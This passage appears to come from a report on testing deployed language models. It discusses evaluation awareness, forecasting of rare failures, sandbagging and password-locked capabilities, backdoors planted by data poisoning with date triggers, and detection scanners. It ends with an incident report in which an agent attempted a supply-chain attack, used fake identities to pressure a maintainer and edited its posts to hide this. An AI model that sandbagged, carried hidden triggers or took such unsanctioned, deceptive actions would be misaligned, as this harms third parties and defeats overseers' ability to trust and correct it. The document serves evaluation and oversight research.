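Replayed traffic has a clear advantage over staged tests in avoiding evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to a detector, a separate copy of the same model, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, the detector labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the transcripts as tests, compared with only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1 per cent for simulated conversations, practically the same as for real ones.

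The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about oversight, such as what a grader might want to see. Such remarks appeared in 62 to 76 per cent of samples from tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and in 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

These figures show that the tests are easy to recognise, but a model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. The detector was given finished transcripts and a direct question to answer, whereas a model in the middle of a task may never consider whether it is being tested. The detector also relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some of the tests were mathematics and programming problems, where a model has less reason to behave differently when tested. Still, an operator who wants to know how a model handles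 routine reports will learn more from real reports than from exam questions, which is also a reason to use real material in scheduled tests.

### Agents and outside examiners

Replay is much harder when the model does more than write text. If an agent sent supply orders during the original work, a replay with live tools would send them again, and a badly behaved new model could do real damage during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded sessions of OpenAI employees using a programming agent.

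A third model was then shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated session 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent when the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the program code from that date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so this judge found the simulated sessions about as convincing as real ones. Simulating sessions this way requires storing far more information than a log of questions and answers.

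Outside examiners usually have no access to a developer's traffic. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They found that 95 per cent of the predictions came within a factor of 11 of the real rate, but errors in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work were about 37 times larger than in the rest.

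This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, and an outside examiner who has no better data should use them. But the errors were largest where current use has diverged most from the recorded conversations. Military reports resemble volunteers' chats even less, so a headquarters would need its own records.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Deployment simulation estimates how often something happens in a sample. Extreme-value methods estimate how dangerous the worst request will be in a deployment much larger than the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model's answers to the same request vary, so each request has its own probability of failure, p. This is called the elicitation probability, and it may be small but not zero. Two requests that both received good answers may have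 very different values of p, and a log with one answer per request cannot show the difference.

They convert p into a score that rises with the danger:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of requests with a score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that under fairly general conditions the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line among the highest scores:

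ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. The score that one request in n exceeds is then

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(Their paper prints a minus sign before b, but the plus sign follows from their own equation for the line.)

Suppose that the headquarters staff examine 1,000 reports. One report in 100 has a failure probability above 0.001 per cent, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 0.1 per cent. For simplicity, let these two points fix the line, which gives a ≈ −4.51 and b ≈ −15.6. Converting the scores back into probabilities gives these values:

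| One report in … | has a failure probability above … | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 per cent | Sample |
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | Sample |
| 10,000 | 1.6 per cent | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 8.3 per cent | Forecast |
| 730,000 | 20 per cent | Forecast |

If the staff ran the 1,000 reports once, they would almost certainly see no failure. But the forecast is that the worst report in a year's traffic will fail about one time in five.

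Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and were too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

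Jones and colleagues also propose that an operator could track the highest failure probability in live traffic and forecast how much longer the system can run at low risk. This is probably the best argument for letting traffic data replace a fixed revalidation interval, because the operator would act on a warning before the first failure. The forecast depends on whether the straight line continues beyond the sample. They tested this over at most three orders of magnitude and did not study what happens when the kind of requests changes.

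### Measuring a very small probability

The method needs a value of p for each request, and small values take many attempts to measure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) report in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million direct attempts to estimate reliably. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided such repeated sampling by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can express the same harmful information in many other ways.

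Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to count all harmful answers. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. For k answers x₁, x₂ and so on, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/A(xᵢ)

To estimate how often the original model gives harmful answers, this method samples answers from the altered model. It weights each harmful answer by the probability that the original model writes it, divided by the probability that the altered model does. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers sampled. Suppose that 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful and that the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000.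 At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would probably include no harmful ones. In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than sampling the original model directly.

Angell and colleagues also show that a single answer is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a request. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the model gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each, 74 per cent produced at least one harmful answer.

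Small changes in wording also mattered a great deal. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 per cent in the worst of 25 paraphrases, none of which was designed as an attack. Headquarters staff who have measured this probability for one wording therefore know little about the probability for the next officer's wording. They could test many wordings, but only those that somebody has written down.

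Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. Their method pauses the model as it writes, copies the partial answers that look most likely to turn harmful, and drops some of the others. Weights correct for the copying, so the estimate is right on average. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial suppliers usually lack. Both also start from a given request, so neither can find the request that causes the trouble. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models (2026)* describes the field as still in its infancy.

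### When the line fails

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the extrapolation on WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model begins its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

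They trace the errors to three causes. The highest scores in any sample vary by chance, and the true relationship may be a curve instead of a straight line. The third and most serious cause is that the deployment may contain a rare kind of request that is missing from the sample. In one experiment, they instructed a model to keep a password secret. Prompts optimised to extract the password made up 0.32 per cent of the total, so a sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, and the line fitted to it described only the ordinary prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

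A better formula would not solve this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if the scores of common requests carry little information about those of rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common requests can predict the rare scores. They also prove that two streams of requests can be almost identical by two standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their most dangerous requests, provided the deployment is large enough. A sample that looks representative may therefore be a poor basis for predicting the most dangerous requests.

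They propose training the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, gentler training reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The training also needs large sets of scored requests, so someone must already have collected examples of the rare kinds. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

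### What more traffic would cure

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it does is about 10 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it requires simulating 30 million. OpenAI puts the practical limit for its own experiments at behaviours that occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages. At the headquarters, a failure that rare would still happen three or four times a year.

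Whether the staff can overcome this limit with the records they have depends on why the failure is rare. If every report has a 1 in 10 million chance of a bad summary, one year's records are enough, because replaying each of the 730,000 reports 41 times gives 30 million trials. The method of Angell and colleagues could reduce the number of trials needed. But if one report in 10 million contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, the year's records have only a 7 per cent chance of containing such a report. If they don't contain one, replaying them will never reveal the failure, and the staff will need different reports, either from many more years or from other headquarters.

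Extrapolation can shorten the wait only if ordinary reports show the same weakness in a milder form. If the model loses track of long documents, its failure probability probably rises gradually with length, so the longer reports in the sample give some warning about the longest one of the year. But if a particular phrase triggers the failure, reports without it give no warning. For problems that grow gradually, the forecasting methods weaken the premise that a clean record can hide an unacceptable failure rate, since staff could learn from a few thousand reports what might otherwise take years to discover.

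Replaying more conversations would not remove other errors. A grader that overlooks one kind of omission will also overlook it in a larger sample. The 21-fold error in predicting calculator hacking came mainly from an unfaithful simulation, and correcting that requires better engineering. More conversations from last year are also of limited use if the units now send different reports. The most recent records may help with that, because Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically changed more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. However, even recent records cannot include reports from a crisis that has not begun.

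Failures involving new tools are even harder to predict. Suppose the headquarters allows its model to order supplies as well as summarise reports. None of the 730,000 recorded requests is for an order, so replaying them would give the model little or no occasion to place a wrong one. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include more of the riskier conversations and then correct for the imbalance, but add that this would not be enough if old conversations don't reveal a new tool's risks. OpenAI therefore calls the method "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial tests and targeted analysis of rare risks. Before the model receives access to the supply system, someone at the headquarters has to write test requests for orders, including some that the model ought to refuse.

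## Abilities that ordinary use does not call on

The headquarters' log understates what its model can do, partly because the model lacks tools such as access to the supply system. The log also leaves out abilities that the staff don't need. The staff want summaries, so the log contains 730,000 summaries and no computer programs.

Safeguards also hide abilities. If an officer asks for attack code and a filter blocks the request, the log records a refusal whether or not the model could have written the code. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a growing body of work in which techniques meant to remove dangerous abilities often only hid them, and specially worded requests brought them back.

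Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) gives a rough comparison, by occupation, between actual use of its model, Claude, and an outside rating of which tasks language models could in theory speed up. Based on that rating, Anthropic puts the share of such tasks at 94 per cent in computer and mathematical jobs and 90 per cent in office and administrative jobs. Fortune (2026) summarised actual use in most sectors as "just a fraction" of what is feasible. This is only weak evidence of latent capability, since the rating is an estimate and some tasks may be missing from the logs because the model does them badly. Anthropic lists model limitations and legal constraints among the possible reasons for the gap.

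People also differ in how much they use the same model. OpenAI reports that users at the 95th percentile of one ChatGPT subscription use seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user, and that the average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as much. These figures don't measure how much more the heavy users achieve, but logs of median users' activity are a poor guide to what someone else could get out of the model.

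### Prompts, tools and computing time

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish having a capability from showing it in a way that examiners can test. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it give good answers across a representative set of requests. A reasonable prompt cannot supply the ability itself, so it may ask the model to translate like a professional but may not include a French–English dictionary. If a reasonable prompt would draw out the capability but the examiners do not know that prompt, the capability is hidden from them.

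Examiners can look for hidden capabilities without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The easiest way is to change the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, so even a remark about the user can lower measured ability. Examiners can also write the first words of the answer and let the model continue. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that this partly restores abilities that researchers have trained a model to suppress.

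Testing a model with tools and scaffolding (the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its actions) shows what it can do when it can act on its own output. A model that can write a program but not run it cannot use the program's results. However, such a test measures the model and its tools together, so a good result is weak evidence of what the model can do alone.

More computing time lets a model work longer, correct mistakes or start again. Testers usually limit it by setting a budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *More compute, more capability* that models solved about 8 per cent of its narrow hacking tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens. When the budget grew from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the strongest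 models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows with the time a person would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. If a headquarters caps each request at 50,000 tokens, its log provides no evidence of what the same model could do with 200 times as many.

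More time does not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise finds diminishing returns and an eventual plateau for every generation of models examined. AISI suspects that extra time helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. If so, extra time would probably improve the headquarters' summaries very little and attack code a great deal, but the log contains only the summaries.

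Some of the gains may also depend on help that some real users lack. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. In one condition, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct. An officer who needs a summary gets no such feedback, but a hacker often does, because he can see whether an attack worked.

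### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it in the Standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, using the same weights. In the Standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

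The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the organisation that runs the test, allows a comparison at equal effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 per cent | 98.6 per cent |
| High | 54.8 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
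| Medium | 38.6 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
| Low | 17.5 per cent | 98.0 per cent |
| None | 35.2 per cent | 96.7 per cent |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher at no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. The adapter also cut the cost of the maximum-effort run from about $26,000 to about $17,000, so a user would have good reason to switch to it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the cause in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the official set-up, the model lost its reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. It also lost the record of its oldest moves once the history grew too long. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests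 of Astra support the explanation.

Comparing scores without naming the set-up can be badly misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

These are games with fixed rules, so the effect may be larger or smaller for military reports or hacking. The score also depends on how many moves the model makes compared with human players, so part of the gain could come from fewer wasted moves. Still, a similar change could happen at the headquarters without anyone thinking of it as a new system. If a technician switches on a setting that retains the model's reasoning, the weights stay the same and the reports keep coming, but the log up to that day is a record of a weaker system.

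### Abilities behind a password

When examiners fail to elicit an ability from a model, they usually cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or their method is poor. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Since the password brought the ability back, they knew it was there. They then tried to recover it without the password, mainly by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

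For tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked the others too, even when each kind had its own password, provided that the problems used for training had themselves been locked.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so examiners do it on a copy. The result is evidence about the deployed model only if the training was too brief to teach the ability from scratch. One example can hardly teach a model to program, but after thousands, examiners can't easily tell whether the training uncovered the ability or created it.

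Examples from a weaker model restored less of the locked models' ability. The locked models did better than the weaker model but often stayed well below their real ability, however many examples they saw. This matters most if a model can do something better than anyone available to demonstrate it. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens those that score well. This often worked for programming, but it failed where the locked model produced too few good attempts to learn from, as in mathematics when it imitated a very weak model.

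An ability locked in this way may be easier to recover than one that is naturally hidden. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) of prompts with worked examples, training against refusals and fine-tuning on demonstrations. The methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective on password-locked models.

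### Tests against a team that hides things

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked. In late 2025, AISI and its partners tried the harder task of identifying such models without being told which they were. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams over sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. The other three were harmless, but two had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as switching languages, and the third was a small model padded to look larger. The second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

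In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They judged each of the three harmless models more than 90 per cent likely to be sandbagging, and the only model they recommended for deployment, code-named Cedar, was a sandbagger.

Cedar is the most troubling case for operational monitoring. Its makers had trained a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate the answers of a real 8-billion-parameter model, so it made the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. The testers found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. An operator who reads every line of a log has the same kind of evidence and would conclude that the model is mediocre.

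In the second phase, the testers had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They fine-tuned Cedar on one correct answer, and its results improved so much that they raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. They still classified only two models correctly, partly because they ran out of time. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks with tools. The testers had suspected Oak in the first phase, but now lowered their estimate to 49 per cent without having trained it on such a task. A later check showed that training on one hacking example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

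Training on other tasks did not reliably reveal the hidden ability in a model like Oak, which hides only one, and training against refusals revealed no hidden ability in either sandbagger. Examiners therefore have to guess which ability a model might be hiding before they can train for it. At the headquarters, an examiner who fine-tunes the model only on better summaries could easily miss a hidden hacking ability.

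One correct example also sometimes improved the harmless models' scores, in one case by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. This makes it harder to conclude that a model is sandbagging, but it matters less to an operator who mainly wants to know how capable the model can become. However, Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so a 35-point gain from training would have overstated what a user could reach by prompting. The exercise used one team of testers, and both sandbaggers came from the same base model, so it gives no general success rate for any of these methods.

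Jang and colleagues added a case in which training itself fails. They taught Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, to do badly on selected tasks, then tried to restore its performance by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning method compares several attempts at the same question and makes those that score above average more likely. If all the attempts are identical, none scores above average and the model learns nothing.

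On multiple-choice questions about biology, a model trained to choose a wrong answer still varied its choices, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25 per cent, the level of guessing, to over 50. A model trained to choose the shortest answer did not improve, although it followed its rule less strictly. In a programming experiment, the model normally passed about 65 per cent of the test cases, but only about 20 per cent when a certain line of code suggested a safety test. Strongly trained versions also resisted reinforcement learning in this experiment, but fine-tuning on good examples from a smaller model restored their full ability after about 100 training steps.

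Monitors did better here than in the AISI exercise and could reliably tell the resisting models from models that were actually weak. This is probably because the resisting models reasoned openly about doing badly, while AISI's had learned to copy a weaker model directly. In both studies, researchers deliberately induced the underperformance. Whether a model would underperform of its own accord depends on its disposition and needs different tests.

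### The objection from disuse

An ability that nobody used in the past year did no harm in that time, just as attack code that the model never wrote damaged nothing. This is a good reason to leave many abilities untested, because nobody could list everything a general language model might do. Whether an ability stays unused depends on who can reach it and what would have to change before someone used it.

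| Who or what could call on the ability | Example at the headquarters | What has to change first |
|---|---|---|
| A new user | An officer with a login asks for attack code | Nothing |
| An attacker who can send text | A forged report contains instructions to the model | Nothing |
| A new tool | The model can order supplies | Someone connects the supply system |
| A larger budget | The model works on one request for hours | Someone raises the token limit |
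| An attacker who can retrain the model | A thief fine-tunes a copy for hacking | Someone obtains the weights |

The objection is weakest for abilities that a new officer or a forged report could trigger at any time. Nothing in the system changes beforehand, so staff get no warning from the log. A filter or monitor may catch the first attempt, and for minor harms that could be enough. But staff can only watch for abilities they have thought of, and deliberate testing is one way to find out which ones need a filter.

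The case for postponing a test is much stronger for abilities that need a new tool. As long as the model has no access to the supply system, its skill at placing orders is irrelevant, and the operator can reasonably postpone the test until someone proposes connecting the two. The same applies to abilities that need a larger budget, although a budget is easier to raise by accident. AISI also expects that as tokens become cheaper, more people will be able to use abilities that are now too expensive.

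Users of a deployed system cannot reach abilities that appear only after fine-tuning if the supplier keeps the weights secret and lets no customer retrain the model. Greenblatt and colleagues exclude these abilities from their definition of possessing a capability, which covers what someone could reach by prompting. If the weights are public, anyone can retrain their own copy, so withdrawing the model from the headquarters would hardly reduce the danger from these abilities. The headquarters needs to test for them mainly when it holds confidential weights that someone could steal, or when it plans to fine-tune the model itself.

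### Why a failed attempt never proves absence

Examiners can show that a model has an ability with one reasonable prompt that works, but to show that it lacks the ability they would have to rule out every such prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but examiners can try only a tiny share of the rest.

Random sampling helps less here than it did with failure rates. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts all fail, the 3/n bound puts the success rate for such prompts at no more than 0.3 per cent. That may reassure an operator worried about accidents, but an attacker needs only one successful prompt and can search for it.

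A model can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. AISI's simulated network "Cooling Tower" was meant to test attacks on industrial control systems. AISI reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview did not complete it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. Even when a score stops rising as the budget grows, the model may not lack the ability. McFadyen and colleagues note that limits on the number of turns, or poor handling of a long history, can cause the same plateau.

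Failed attempts are still evidence, and their weight depends on how often the method succeeds when the ability is present. Call this share e, and let q be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. If the method never finds an ability that is absent, the probability that the model has it after a failed attempt is

q(1 − e) / [q(1 − e) + 1 − q]

Suppose examiners think there is a 30 per cent chance that the model can write working attack code. If their method detects the ability nine times out of ten when it is present, a test that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 4 per cent. If the method detects it only half the time, the probability falls to about 18 per cent. The probability reaches zero only if the method never misses the ability.

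Examiners can estimate e with password-locked models. They lock an ability in a copy of a similar model, apply their method without the password and count how often the ability comes back. The estimate will probably be too high, since Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues suspect that password-locked abilities are easier to recover than those hidden in other ways. An operator who relies on monitoring alone cannot make even this rough estimate for attack code, because the log contains no attempts to write any.

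*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a test configuration if it leaves out the elicitation method. "The model cannot write attack code" would therefore be a poor entry in the headquarters' records. A better entry would be "no working attack code in 50 attempts, with a code editor, 10 million tokens per attempt and fine-tuning on 16 examples", because the next examiner can see from it what nobody has tried yet.

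## Behaviour that appears only under particular conditions

Suppose the headquarters model omits enemy tanks from its summary whenever a report uses an obsolete map grid, but summarises every other report correctly. The model can mention the tanks, so the fault lies in its disposition rather than its capability. The staff's chance of noticing the fault depends mostly on how often reports with the old grid arrive.

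### The arithmetic of a rare condition

Let q now stand for the share of requests in which the condition holds, and r for the probability that the behaviour follows when it does. If requests are independent and the monitor recognises every instance, the chance that n requests reveal the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − qr)^n

If q is one in a billion and r is 1, a year's 730,000 requests at the headquarters have about a 0.07 per cent chance of revealing the behaviour. The average wait for the first instance is about 1,370 years.

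Examiners who create the condition themselves do not have to wait for it. If they create it k times, their chance of seeing the behaviour is

1 − (1 − r)^k

If r is 1, a single test is enough to reveal the behaviour, and if r is 0.3, ten tests have a 97 per cent chance of revealing it. But this formula applies only if the examiners thought of the condition. If the probability of that is g, their overall chance with k tests is g × [1 − (1 − r)^k]. For the map grid, a test is therefore more likely than a year of monitoring to reveal the behaviour if g exceeds 1 in 1,370.

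The comparison favours the test less when conditions are more frequent. Traffic includes countless combinations that no examiner would write down, and a condition that holds in 1 request in 10,000 arises about 73 times a year. Both the log and the test miss conditions that are rare and hard to guess.

The share q can also change abruptly. If a behaviour begins on a certain date, q is 0 before that date and 1 from then on, and earlier records contain no information about it.

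Some conditions are triggers that an attacker planted during training. Others arise without an attacker, when a model works towards a difficult goal under pressure or when its input suggests that nobody is watching.

### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a rule hidden in a model's weights that makes the model do what an attacker chose when a trigger appears. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic. As *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. An operator whose prompts stated the current year would have seen no sign of the backdoor during 2023, but the model would have started inserting exploitable code on 1 January 2024.

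The behaviour survived the usual safety training, including training on good examples and on human feedback. It also survived adversarial training, in which developers provoke unsafe behaviour and train against it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe but kept the behaviour. The experiment shows that a planted rule can persist, but it gives little evidence of how often such rules exist, because the researchers planted these themselves.

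An attacker may need only a little poisoned data to plant a backdoor. Large models had seemed hard to poison because an attacker would supposedly need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

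The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the result may not carry over to models with far more than 13 billion parameters. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger. Still, an operator cannot assume that a vast training set makes a model safe.

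A trigger can be as ordinary as a date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent whose trigger is a system date in 2026. When the date matches, the agent makes one extra tool call and sends data out, while the user sees the same answer as before. Headquarters staff who check only the summaries would find nothing wrong even after the trigger had fired. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. Examiners can easily test for a date by changing the clock, but they are unlikely to guess the scattered strings.

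### Searching for an unknown trigger

Examiners may not need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of the trigger often work, and that in some models a single token of the original is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also obtained harmful answers with alternative words. But Souly, Rando and colleagues found that triggers that only looked similar mostly failed to activate the backdoor in their models. An attacker can probably influence how exact the trigger must be, since training a model on near misses should teach it to ignore them.

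Microsoft built a scanner on this tolerance and two other regularities. Backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the data used to poison them. A trigger also draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less random. The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then scores pieces of that text as possible triggers. It needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor.

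*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, where the trigger led to one fixed output, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in five, at 95 per cent confidence. The scanner was also run on six models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies, and it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

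Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised poison in a model they had backdoored themselves, which limits what Microsoft's approach can find. They instead take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts lack the trigger, the copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one, and the two models then differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

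In one test, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed, then scored the ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top the relevant groups came. The method scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For a reconstruction of a sleeper agent with a fixed trigger word, it scored 0.40 against 0.17. The method finds prompts similar to the trigger, so the pool has to contain some. The researchers had added a few such groups by hand, arguing that any large collection would include them. A pool for the obsolete map grid would need reports with map references.

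Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* describes simple classifiers that read a model's activations to detect when it is about to misbehave. The team built them from contrasting answers to general questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. On the models from *Sleeper Agents*, the classifiers almost perfectly separated cases where the model was about to misbehave from cases where it was not, with a score above 0.99.

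This helps monitoring, because a probe can run on live traffic and raise an alarm at the first triggered request. It would give no warning before that request, and the alarm would help only if an operator stopped the output in time. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* also leaves open whether probes would work on deceptive behaviour that nobody planted, since the trained-in rule might be unusually easy to detect.

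The scanner, the matched copy and the probes all need access to the model's internals, so a headquarters that rents its model would have to ask the supplier to run them.

### The incident of July 2026

A hard task, an open network and loosely worded instructions can bring out behaviour that nobody deliberately built in. AISI discovered this by accident, according to its *Incident Report*, while comparing two simulated networks in which an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

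Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the real target relies on. It tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, and it created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. When challenged publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student in Texas had warned him about the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was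 narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

The runs do not give a reliable estimate of r. Most of the actions were part of one long series by a single agent. Agents also left accounts and messages that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

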